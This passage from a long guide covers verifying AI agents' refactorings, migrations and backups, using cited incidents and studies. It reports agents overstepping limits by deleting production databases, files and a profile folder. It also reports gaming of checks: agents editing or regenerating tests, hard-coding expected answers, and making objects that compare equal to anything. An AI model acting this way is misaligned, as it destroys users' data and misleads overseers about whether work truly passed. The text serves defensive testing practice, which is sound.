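A staged plan does not protect data that it leaves out. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who works on a platform for online courses, started moving a different and much smaller website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a four-stage plan that would switch the site's main address only after everything worked. Grigorev used the agent Claude Code to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases. Terraform relies on a "state file" that records which resources it manages.

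Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the whole setup as new and began creating duplicate resources. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran "terraform destroy", which deleted everything the old file listed, including the course platform's database with two and a half years of homework and projects.

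The database's automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database after 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the deletion would not have happened if the state files hadn't also been swapped.

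The frame condition was the clause that failed. Grigorev wanted the existing infrastructure left untouched, but nobody checked that it would be before the command ran. Checking the website's own data would not have helped, because the loss was elsewhere. Comparing the resources Terraform was about to destroy with the list of duplicates would have exposed the mistake. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand.

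The evidence is thinner for a file move in July 2025. *Incident 1178* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of AI failures, says that product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's agent Gemini CLI permanently deleted his files. The agent tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if the folder existed. Gupta believed that the files then overwrote one another until only one was left.

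Programmers disputed that last part in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another quoted Gupta as saying that AI had helped with the analysis and that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked. The evidence for the loss is therefore Gupta's report, and its mechanism is unconfirmed. If the folder was missing, as Gemini's messages also suggested, the first thing to fail was the precondition that the destination exists. The agent could have checked for the folder by listing it before the first move, and stopped if the first file did not arrive.

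The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 caused the loss of a personal project's live data in July 2026 by giving Prisma the wrong address while repairing the database's structure. Older versions of Prisma plan a change by replaying all past migrations in a "shadow database", a disposable second database that the software wipes at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent, which the developer had given access to the live data, supplied the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

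The site lost nearly 130 records about software tools, along with its users and reviews, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database. Prisma started to rebuild the tables from an outdated set of migrations that didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two vanished completely. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These accounts are based on the developer's own post, but Madden, writing for the company that makes the tool, refers to what appears to be the same case and confirms that this mistake would erase a live database.

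The command's precondition is that the shadow address leads to a database nobody needs, and here it did not. The agent could have checked this by comparing two addresses. The command also violated its preservation condition, which is that planning a change should not alter any live data.

Madden argues that tools are more to blame than agents for losses like this, because agents often bypass a warning when the error message names the option that switches it off. Madden has a product to sell, but the argument fits this case, because Prisma gave no warning before it wiped the database. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It also records each database's schema version and won't run a migration that starts from a different one.

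Prisma 8 also checks each operation before and after it runs. In Madden's example, which adds a phone number column, the first check confirms that the column is missing (a precondition) and the second confirms that it exists (a change condition). Neither check compares the existing rows with their earlier contents, so whoever writes the plan still has to add that check.

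## Back up: a copy that can be restored

Grigorev got the course platform's database back only because Amazon's support staff found another copy of it. Checking a refactoring or migration also requires a saved copy of the old version, so someone has to have backed up the data properly beforehand.

"Back up" makes a promise in three clauses. If s_t stands for the data as it was at time t, the first clause is

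**restore(backup(s_t)) = s_t**

Restoring the copy must return the data exactly as it was at time t, so any compression has to be lossless. The copy must also survive whatever destroys the original, and making it must leave the original untouched.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A perfect copy on the same disk as the original is lost if that disk breaks. An encrypted copy in another city will survive a fire at the office, but nobody can restore it without the key. An agent could put a good copy in a safe place and then delete the original while tidying up.

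The promise also differs from those of the other verbs in its timing. After an agent refactors a module, a reviewer can compare the two versions right away, but the first two clauses of "back up" concern a restore that may not happen for years. By then the disk may have decayed, or the company may have upgraded to software that cannot read the old format. The message "backup completed" shows only that a command finished without reporting an error. IASME's *The Cyber Essentials guide to backing up your data*, written for a British security scheme, lists relying on such messages without practising recovery among the biggest causes of failure.

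### Testing a restore

"A backup you have never restored is unverified," according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from a company that hosts databases. Its restore drill loads the copy into a temporary database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live database, and looks at a few recent rows. The guide puts the temporary database on the same server as the live one, which is convenient but doesn't show what would happen if that server were gone. If the web shop backs up its database at 02:00 every night, a fuller test would go like this:

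1. Take a separate machine that cannot reach the live database. If the restore needs a password or file that exists only on the live server, it will fail now instead of after a disaster.
2. Restore the copy by following the written instructions, and stop at the first error.
3. Compare the result with row counts and checksums recorded for the data as of 02:00. The live database is a poor reference because it also contains every order since then.
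4. Start the shop's software on the restored data and do some ordinary work, such as opening an old invoice. This can reveal that the backup left out something stored elsewhere, like product photos or a settings file. Switch off emails and payments first, or the test may charge real customers.
5. Write down how long the restore took and how old the copy was.

Many backup scripts check the archive, the file that holds the copy, only by comparing its original checksum with one computed later. A match shows that the archive has not changed since the script made it, but not that it ever contained the right data. If someone gave the script the wrong folder, the checksums will still match. A checksum is more useful after a successful restore test, because a match then means that the archive is still the one that passed.

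A test checks only one copy, and a software upgrade can break later backups. IASME therefore recommends testing at least monthly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *World Backup Day* sets a lower bar of regularly restoring at least one file or folder. Restoring one file would reveal a missing password, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the backup lacks a database table.

### Copying data while it changes

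Copying a large database takes time, and customers keep ordering while it runs. Suppose the backup copies the shop's customer table at 02:00 and its order table at 02:10. At 02:05 a new customer registers and places an order. The copy contains the order but not the customer who placed it. The live database was never in that state, so the copy doesn't equal s_t for any time t, even though the backup copied each table correctly.

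Closing the shop during the backup would prevent this but cost sales. The usual alternative is a snapshot, which preserves the contents of a disk or database at one instant. Customers can keep changing the live data while the backup reads the snapshot.

A third method keeps a copy of the database and its log, in which the database software records every change. Railway offers a version that makes a full copy each week and a smaller one each day, and saves the log continuously. To return to 16:59, the software loads an earlier copy into a new database and replays the logged changes up to that time. The old database stays in place, so someone can inspect the new one before switching over.

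None of these methods automatically keeps two separate systems consistent with each other. If the shop stores its invoices as files outside the database and backs up those files an hour after the database, the restored shop can have invoices for orders it has no record of.

### What a copy from 02:00 is worth at 17:00

Suppose an agent deletes the shop's database at 17:00, and the last backup was made at 02:00. Even if the restore works perfectly, the shop loses fifteen hours of orders. At forty orders an hour, 600 customers are waiting for parcels that the shop has no record of. This loss doesn't violate the backup's guarantee, which covers only the data as of 02:00. If the restore takes four hours, the shop is also closed until 21:00.

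Engineers call these two quantities the recovery point, meaning how recent the copy is, and the recovery time. The step "back up the database" sets no limit on either. If the plan instead required a backup that loses at most one hour of orders, a reviewer could see that a nightly copy isn't enough. Saving the log would reduce the loss to minutes, but only if someone had turned on log saving beforehand, because the software can't replay changes it never saved.

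A copy can also be too recent. Suppose the script that cut the shop's delivery notes to 50 characters ran ten days before anyone noticed. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. On that schedule, every daily copy would contain the shortened notes, and the shop would have to restore a weekly one. A "rolling" backup, which keeps overwriting the copy with the latest version of the files, is worse. Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012), in *Data Backup Options*, warn that it can silently carry corruption from the original into the copy.

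### Keeping the copy out of harm's way

No copy survives everything, so a contract should list the losses a backup has to survive, such as a broken disk, a fire, a stolen password, or an agent with permission to delete the database. Nobody can fully test whether the copy would survive these losses without destroying the original, so people have to work out what the two have in common, such as a disk or a password.

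The best-known backup rule, called 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of any important file, counting the original, on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Ruggiero and Heckathorn set it out in a paper for US-CERT, a US government computer-security team, and credit it to Peter Krogh's book on managing digital photographs. Using two types of storage protects against a fault that affects only one type, and the distant copy protects against a fire or burglary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also tells businesses to follow the rule, and defines a backup as a copy kept separate from the company's main systems.

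The rule has a gap, because all three copies can be connected to the same network at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many attacks in which ransomware, software that encrypts files and demands payment, also reached backups on connected drives. *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post by James L for the centre, therefore adds that at least one backup should be offline at any given time. For cloud storage, the post recommends letting the computers that make backups add new ones but not overwrite old ones.

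That last measure suits AI agents well because an agent with permission only to add backups can't destroy earlier good ones by mistake, though it can still make a bad one.

### How GitLab's backups failed together

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and manage code. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company nearly lost a full day of its users' data despite having several ways to recover it. Late that evening, an engineer repairing the standby database, which mirrored the main one, meant to empty the standby's data folder but emptied the main database's instead. The engineer noticed and stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

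GitLab's staff then went through their options:

| Method | What they found | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage was empty | The export program was for an older version of the database and stopped with an error |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks | None existed for the database | Staff had never switched them on, assuming that the other methods were enough |
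| Standby database | It was empty too | An engineer had wiped it earlier that evening as part of the repair |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | It worked | It was almost 24 hours old |

The export program had sent emails about its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab's staff received no message of either success or failure, and assumed the exports had succeeded.

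By luck, an engineer had made an extra snapshot at about 17:20 for an unrelated experiment, so GitLab lost about six hours of data instead of twenty-four. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back from the test system's slow disks took around 18 hours.

Even the copy that worked was incomplete. GitLab deleted all webhooks, which are automatic messages to other services, when it loaded a snapshot into its test system, so that tests wouldn't trigger them. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot. They also raised the database's counters by 100,000 so that new records wouldn't reuse numbers the site had assigned during the lost hours. The code was in separate storage and survived, so some projects had code but no database entry. GitLab could re-create those projects only in basic form, without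 their lists of bugs and tasks.

If failures were unrelated, three methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But GitLab's failures were related. Staff left the disk snapshots off because they trusted the exports, and the repair that emptied the standby also led to the deletion of the main database. A single restore test would have exposed the empty storage, but GitLab found that nobody had been responsible for running one.

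### Two incidents with AI agents

In August 2026 a user reported asking Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, deleted the folder, and then replied, "Sorry, typo." The agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes the Windows folder C:\Users as /c/Users, and this may have caused the confusion.

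The user wrote that the agent had wiped the entire drive. Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users' folders!*, points out that the command in the user's screenshots covered only the profile folder, so Windows remained intact. But that folder holds a person's documents, pictures and settings, which are harder to replace than Windows.

If the report is accurate, the agent broke the third clause. The copying may have been harmless, because the deletion happened during cleanup. The clause therefore has to cover everything the agent does during the step, including removing temporary files. Read-only access to the original would have blocked the deletion.

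The other incident concerns the second clause. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. The database was on a storage volume at Railway, which kept the volume's backups in the same place. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the database and backups disappearing together and calls such backups "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". The newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

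Crane wrote this a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Railway has its reputation to protect, but if it had falsely claimed that all the data was back, Crane could easily have contradicted it.

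PocketOS still had no copy that it could restore by itself when it needed one. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay before such deletions take effect, and the delay also applies to the backups. Railway still warns in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and for this reason it advises customers in its restore guide to keep exports elsewhere.

Neither incident shows how often agents fail at backups. Estimating that rate would also require counting the backups that agents made without trouble, and people rarely post about those.

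### "Back up, then change"

Plans for risky work often contain the steps "back up the database" and "run the migration", in that order. An agent can complete both as written and still leave the shop with nothing to restore, because the first step counts as done once the backup command finishes, even if the copy is unusable. Several checks belong between the two steps.

The copy has to contain the right data. Checking this for a database means restoring the backup on another machine and comparing the result with the original as it was when the backup was made. A folder of files is easier to check, because a plain copy is already in the form that someone would restore, and a program can compare the two folders file by file.

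The copy also has to be independent of the original. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, describes a developer's report that Claude Code was told to work only on copies of some files. The test copy included 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. The agent needed to look for pointers before it deleted anything. Comparing the folders would not have revealed them, since a pointer leads to the same contents as the original.

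The account that the agent uses for the migration should not be able to delete or overwrite the backup. Someone can test this by putting a dummy file next to the backup, with the same permissions, and checking that the account cannot delete it.

The original needs a check too. Comparing its checksum with one taken before the backup shows whether the third clause held, provided nobody was changing the data in the meantime.

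The last check is how old the copy will be when the migration starts. If the copy dates from 14:00, the restore test runs until 16:00, and the migration destroys the database at 16:05, the shop loses two hours of orders. To prevent this, the shop can stop taking orders at 14:00, or save the log somewhere safe and replay the later changes. It could also make a second copy just before the migration, but that copy would be untested. If none of these is practical, someone at the shop should decide whether losing two hours of orders is acceptable before the agent starts the migration.

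## Checking the promise by running both versions

Anyone with a saved copy of the old program can test a refactoring by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. The contract for "refactor" requires the versions to agree on every input in a stated range, but a test can try only some of them. Testing can therefore show that a refactoring broke the contract, which takes only one mismatch, but it can't prove that the contract holds. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a passed test suite as evidence of the tested behaviour only.

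The table lists four ways to run such a test, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What goes in | What the tester compares | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Inputs that programmers chose earlier | New results with answers the programmers wrote down | Anything nobody thought to check |
| Characterization tests | Inputs that someone has already run through the old version | New results with the old version's saved results | Inputs missing from the recording |
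| Property-based tests | Random inputs from a generator | New results with a general rule | Changes that still obey the rule |
| Differential testing | Any number of generated inputs | New results with the old version's results on the same inputs | Inputs that the generator rarely makes, and effects that the comparison leaves out |

### From saved examples to general rules

Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026), in *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, use the example of a bank-account function that subtracts a withdrawal from the balance unless the withdrawal is greater than the balance. If an agent refactors the function and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", customers can no longer empty their accounts.

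One existing test might withdraw 30 from an account that holds 100, and another might try to withdraw 150. Together they run both branches of the code, so branch coverage, the share of branches that the tests run, is 100%. Both tests pass on the faulty version, because only a withdrawal of exactly 100 would reveal the change.

Many existing tests check even less than this, especially if an agent wrote them. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained no explicit checks or only weak ones. A test without an explicit check passes as long as the program doesn't crash.

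If a refactoring renames an internal function, the existing tests that call it need updating, and the agent being tested shouldn't be the one to update them. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring tasks, handles this by specifying the new interface in most of those tasks and preparing the updated tests in advance.

Characterization tests need no hand-written answers. Feathers proposed them for old code without tests. A programmer runs the old version on a set of inputs and saves the results, which *Machine Learning and Evolutionary Computing for GUI-based Regression Testing* (2018) calls the "golden master". The new version then has to reproduce them, whether or not they were correct. This suits refactoring, which has to preserve bugs too. Replaying one month's recorded withdrawals would reveal the faulty bank function if any customer emptied an account that month.

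Software can also generate the test inputs. *RefAgent* (2025) describes a refactoring system that generates extra tests from the original program before it changes anything, since tests generated afterwards would record the new behaviour as correct.

A property-based test replaces the saved answers with a rule that should hold for every input, and a generator supplies random inputs to try it on. The rule has to be strong enough to fail when the code is wrong. "The balance never falls below zero" is true of the faulty bank function, and would be true even of one that refused every withdrawal. A better rule is that any withdrawal up to the full balance reduces the balance by the amount withdrawn. Even this rule catches the fault only if the generator happens to pick an amount equal to the balance.

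Bauer and colleagues built a tool that derives both the rules and the generators from the old code. It treats "amount equals balance" as a separate case and generates inputs for it. Researchers measure such tests by planting small faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests detect. On a collection of numerical functions, the tool's tests detected 63.8% of the mutants, against 55.2% for ordinary generated tests. On 11 larger Java projects, however, the tool could produce working rules for only 2.8% of the functions, and its tests detected 48.6% of the mutants, against 50.9% for ordinary tests.

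Property-based tests may also add little to a good existing suite. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examined four modules, in which property-based tests detected only 3 of 366 mutants that the hand-written tests had missed. But each property test detected far more mutants than each hand-written one, so property tests may be more useful for code with few tests.

### How differential fuzzing works

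In differential testing, the old version supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write answers or rules. Fuzzing means generating large numbers of inputs automatically, usually by making random changes to earlier ones. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, describe a tool that combines the two for Python and Java programs:

1. A language model reads the old program and at least one example input, and writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a program that searches a sorted list, the generator makes sorted lists and picks a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not.
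2. The tool tries the generator on 100 random strings of bytes. The old program must finish normally on every input that results. If it doesn't, the language model gets the error messages and tries again, with three attempts in total.
3. The fuzzer runs both versions on each input and compares the results. It also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, and changes the bytes in ways that lead to new parts.
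4. The tool stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds, and lists the inputs on which the versions disagreed.

Dristi and Dwyer compared the tool with three language models that judged pairs of programs by reading them. When the new program was a separately written solution to the same problem, the tool detected 92% of the pairs that behaved differently, and the models detected between 51% and 82%. The models also had to give counterexamples, but for one model, as few as 11% of these produced different results. All of the tool's counterexamples did, because it had already run them. The correct answers came from existing test suites, so the evaluation couldn't count differences that those suites had missed.

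The tool compares only what a function returns or a program prints. If the new billing module emailed customers before saving their invoices, or reworded the log line that triggers alerts, the tool would find no difference. It also counts two failures as agreement, even if the old version reported an unknown customer and the new one crashed for another reason. Because the generator is meant to produce valid inputs, the tool hardly tests error handling. Of about 459,000 inputs in the evaluation, only 8 made the old program fail. Checking a contract that covers exceptions requires a second generator for invalid inputs and a comparison of the error each version raises.

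### The chance of missing a difference

Suppose the new version gives a different result on a fraction p of inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so n inputs all miss it with probability

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the refactored billing module gets one order in a thousand wrong, running both versions on 1,000 random orders has a 37% chance of missing the fault, and running them on 3,000 has a 5% chance. In general, if a fault affects a fraction p of orders, it takes about 3/p random orders to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, so a fault that affects one order in a million needs about three million. If the versions agree on 3,000 random orders, that is good evidence that they differ on no more than 0.1% of such orders. At that rate, a shop with a million orders a year could still send a thousand wrong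 invoices a year.

Short runs are still worthwhile because many faults affect a large share of inputs. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) found that 76% of the mutants detected by property-based tests were caught within the first 20 inputs. This fits the formula, since a fault that affects a tenth of all inputs has only a 12% chance of going undetected in 20 inputs.

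The formula is harder to apply to real inputs, partly because p depends on where they come from. If a generator picks the balance and the withdrawal independently, in whole cents from 0 to 100.00, the two are equal about once in 10,000 tries. Even 3,000 tries would miss the bank function's fault 74% of the time. But customers empty their accounts on purpose, for instance to close them, so in real use the fault might affect one withdrawal in a hundred. Tracking coverage doesn't necessarily help, because ordinary withdrawals already reach both branches.

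For some generators p is zero. For example, one that makes only whole numbers would never reveal a difference between round(sum(x)) and sum(round(x)).

Recorded inputs are realistic but rarely independent. Three thousand orders from one week in June may consist mostly of the same few products, and none will include a Christmas discount or the date 29 February. They might test the code no more thoroughly than a few dozen independent orders would. A sensible test therefore mixes recorded orders with random ones and adds boundary cases by hand, such as an empty order, a price of zero, and withdrawals of exactly the balance, one cent less and one cent more.

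### What fuzzing found in 3,538 rewrites

In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer used an earlier form of this method to measure how often language models change what a program does. Their paper, *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, took 364 short Python programs from three standard collections and had six models rewrite each one twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. This produced 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 were left to analyse after removing those that timed out or didn't compile.

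A fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each complete program. A rewrite counted as not equivalent if any input gave a different output. GPT-4o did best, with 19% of its rewrites not equivalent, followed by Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5 at 22% each, CodeLlama at 26%, StarChat2 at 34% and Codestral at 35%. Simplifying was no safer than optimizing, with about 26% of rewrites not equivalent for both.

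Dristi and Dwyer then ran the collections' own tests on the rewrites that the fuzzer had caught:

| Collection | Tests per program | Rewrites analysed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |
| All three | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 |

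The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about 21.7%. A reviewer is more likely to want the share of passing rewrites that are faulty, which is about 7% if all the equivalent rewrites passed.

APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code. The orders from one week in June have the same problem.

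The true rate of changed behaviour was probably higher than 26%. Some of the 830 discarded rewrites didn't compile, so they certainly didn't preserve behaviour. The fuzzer must also have missed some differences, since even 2,000 independent inputs have a 14% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a thousand. But the study doesn't show how much the differences would matter to the programs' users.

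It also doesn't show how often models break the promise in "refactor", because the prompts didn't use that word. They used "optimize" and "simplify", which carry no agreed rule about what must stay the same. The prompts included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model couldn't rewrite it safely, but they didn't require its outputs to stay the same. A model could reasonably simplify a function by dropping a case that seemed like it would never occur.

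Most of the six models were also old by 2026, and none worked as an agent. Each answered a single prompt and couldn't run its own code to check it. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and explicitly told them to speed up programs without changing behaviour that callers could see. When the agents kept the original programming language, 13.5% of their attempts still failed the comparison with the old version. The two rates aren't comparable because the programs and tests differed, but the check is clearly still necessary with newer models. Some of the remaining faults are also small. One rewrite of a network address package passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks and got only some obscure rules wrong.

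### Programs that give different answers each time

Comparing the old and new versions is simple only if the program always gives the same result for the same input. Many programs don't, so the tester should first run the old version twice on the same input. If those results differ, a difference between the old and new versions may not be caused by the change.

Wang and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests five times and dropped 31 tasks whose results varied. Five runs won't expose every unstable program. If a result differs in one run in twenty, all five runs will show the usual result 77% of the time. A company also has to test its billing module even if the results vary, whereas a benchmark can leave such programs out.

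Programs usually compute random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the tester can often control them easily by giving both versions the same seed. This works only if both versions draw their random numbers in the same order. If the new module picks a discount code before an invoice number and the old one did the reverse, both values will change although nothing is wrong. The tester then has to leave those values out of the comparison, or compare how often each one occurs over many runs.

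Clocks cause false alarms too. An invoice from the old version at 23:59 and one from the new version at 00:01 have different dates. The tester can replace the real clock with the same fixed time for both versions, then repeat the comparison with other fixed times, including midnight and the end of a month.

Tests that would call a network service need a stand-in for it, called a mock, that returns prepared replies. Without one, running both versions of the billing module could charge real customers twice. But a mock does only what its author wrote, so it may never be slow or return an error, as a real payment service sometimes does. Agents seem to rely on mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their test changes, against 26% for other authors. The comparison should also include the requests each version sends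 to the mock, because the new module could request the same payment twice and still produce an invoice that looks right.

When a program adds the same decimal numbers in a different order, the last digits of the result can differ. Wang and colleagues allowed differences of about one part in a billion. A tolerance like this belongs in the contract because it is a permitted difference. It has to be small, because a tolerance of one cent would have hidden the billing module's change in tax from 0.60 to 0.61.

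A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Programmers often rerun such a test until it passes, which can hide a real fault. If the new version fails one run in three, it has a 96% chance of passing at least once in three runs. Running both versions the same number of times and comparing how often each fails is a better check.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) makes these choices part of the definition of equivalence. The tester must state the range of inputs, the behaviour to compare, what the comparison assumes about outside services, and what happens if a program runs out of time. The verdict can be "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". "Unclear" is useful because the tester doesn't have to count a run that timed out as a pass or a failure.

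### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the tests can make a broken refactoring pass without deleting anything. If the agent replaces the golden master with results from the new version, the test compares the new version with itself and passes no matter what changed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that coding agents changed test files in 472 of 1,259 fixes for slow code (37%) but removed tests in only three. Most of the test files that the agent Codex changed were golden files it had regenerated in a single project.

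Such edits can be legitimate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, largely because the task asked for new tests, but they also removed 101 lines that checked results. Some of those lines may have tested code that no longer existed. Liang and colleagues point out that a pass after a test has changed can mean that the test improved or became weaker.

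Restoring the original tests helps tell these cases apart. In one experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewrote working code in 20 runs to match an outdated instruction file. When the researchers restored the original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

Agents can also cheat openly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks in which a test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. Some agents edited the tests although the prompt forbade it. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to any text. These models are now old, and ordinary work seldom forces an agent to choose between failing and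 cheating, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday refactoring. But the results show that telling an agent not to touch the tests is weak protection.

**Frozen tests.** The tester keeps the original tests where the agent can't write, and copies them over the agent's versions before the final run. The training system in *FrogNano* (2026) does this, so weakening a protected test has no effect. The agent can still change unprotected tests and the settings that decide which tests run. The tester should freeze the golden files and settings too, and can use checksums to confirm that none of them has changed. Freezing doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the tests.

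Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because tests help show what the code should do. Hiding tests should reduce performance less in a refactoring, because the agent can run the old program to see what the new one should do. The tester can also generate new inputs after the agent has finished, so the agent can't memorise the answers.

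Agents do sometimes memorise tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build large programs from a specification and some visible tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, especially in larger programs. That gap includes honest mistakes as well as cheating.

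Even good hidden tests can leave part of the task unchecked. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents to rebuild a web page table as a reusable library in another framework. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests without seeing the test code. In 7 of those 12, they put some of the tested behaviour in a demonstration page instead, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one case, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. The tests compared behaviour correctly, but nothing checked the change condition that a working library should exist.

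A plan can set a coverage floor, which is the minimum share of the old code that the tests must run before the agent starts. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) sets separate minimums for lines and branches, and requires tests for the most critical paths. Checking coverage again at the end can reveal deleted tests, and FreshBrew, a benchmark for code migration, has a coverage rule for this reason. But coverage counts code that ran even if no test checked the result. To find out whether the tests would detect faults, the tester can plant some in a copy of the old version, as *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) does for its characterization tests.

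A second program or agent, with no stake in the first agent's success, can look for differences between the two versions. The benchmark SWE Refactor Bench uses separate verifiers. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach that Meta tried on its own code, in which language models write tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Over about six weeks, the researchers asked engineers about 41 differences the tests had found. The engineers confirmed 8 as faults, 4 of which would have caused serious failures.

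At Meta, someone had to ask the engineer whether each difference was intentional, because most code changes are supposed to alter behaviour. If the plan step is "refactor", nobody needs to ask, because any repeatable difference that the contract doesn't permit is a breach.

The checker should have to support each objection with a counterexample that anyone can run on both versions. Reviewers don't have to trust the checker's reasoning, and the agent can't plausibly deny the difference. If the checker finds no counterexample, it should report how many inputs it tried, where they came from and how much of the code they reached. The agent also needs a way to stop and report a conflict between the tests and its instructions. When Zhong and colleagues added that option, GPT-5's rate of cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

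## Checking the promise by rules and proof

A proof can cover every order a web shop might receive, which running both versions of a program can't do. The easiest way to get such a guarantee is to make only edits that are safe whenever certain conditions hold. Refactoring tools in code editors such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA work this way. The programmer picks a refactoring from a menu, and the tool edits the code only after checking that the refactoring's preconditions hold. Opdyke had this kind of tool in mind in 1992.

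### The name clash that "rename" must avoid

Suppose the billing module keeps the tax rate, 20%, in a variable called "rate" that all its functions can read. One function also has a variable of its own called "discount", set to 5, and returns

price + price × rate / 100 − discount

For a price of 100 the result is 115. A programmer now wants to rename "discount" to "rate". If the tool simply replaces the text, the function gets its own variable called "rate", which hides the shared one, and the formula becomes

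price + price × rate / 100 − rate

Both uses of "rate" now mean 5, so the customer pays 100 instead of 115. The program still runs without any error message.

The precondition for "rename" is that each use of a name will still refer to the same item afterwards. To check this, the tool finds which variable each use refers to now and works out which one it would refer to under the new name. Here, a reference to the tax rate would become a reference to the discount, so the tool should stop and report the clash.

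A simpler rule would forbid any new name that already occurs in the program. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless renames, such as one in a function that never reads the tax rate. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) describes both kinds of mistake in existing tools. Preconditions that are too weak allow incorrect changes, and ones that are too strong prevent correct changes. Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues found in *Detecting overly strong preconditions in refactoring engines* that the second kind is common enough that 32% of the test suites of Eclipse and another Java tool were about it. Overly strict rules can also make code less safe, because a programmer or agent who can't use the tool may make the edit by hand without any check.

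### Bugs in refactoring tools

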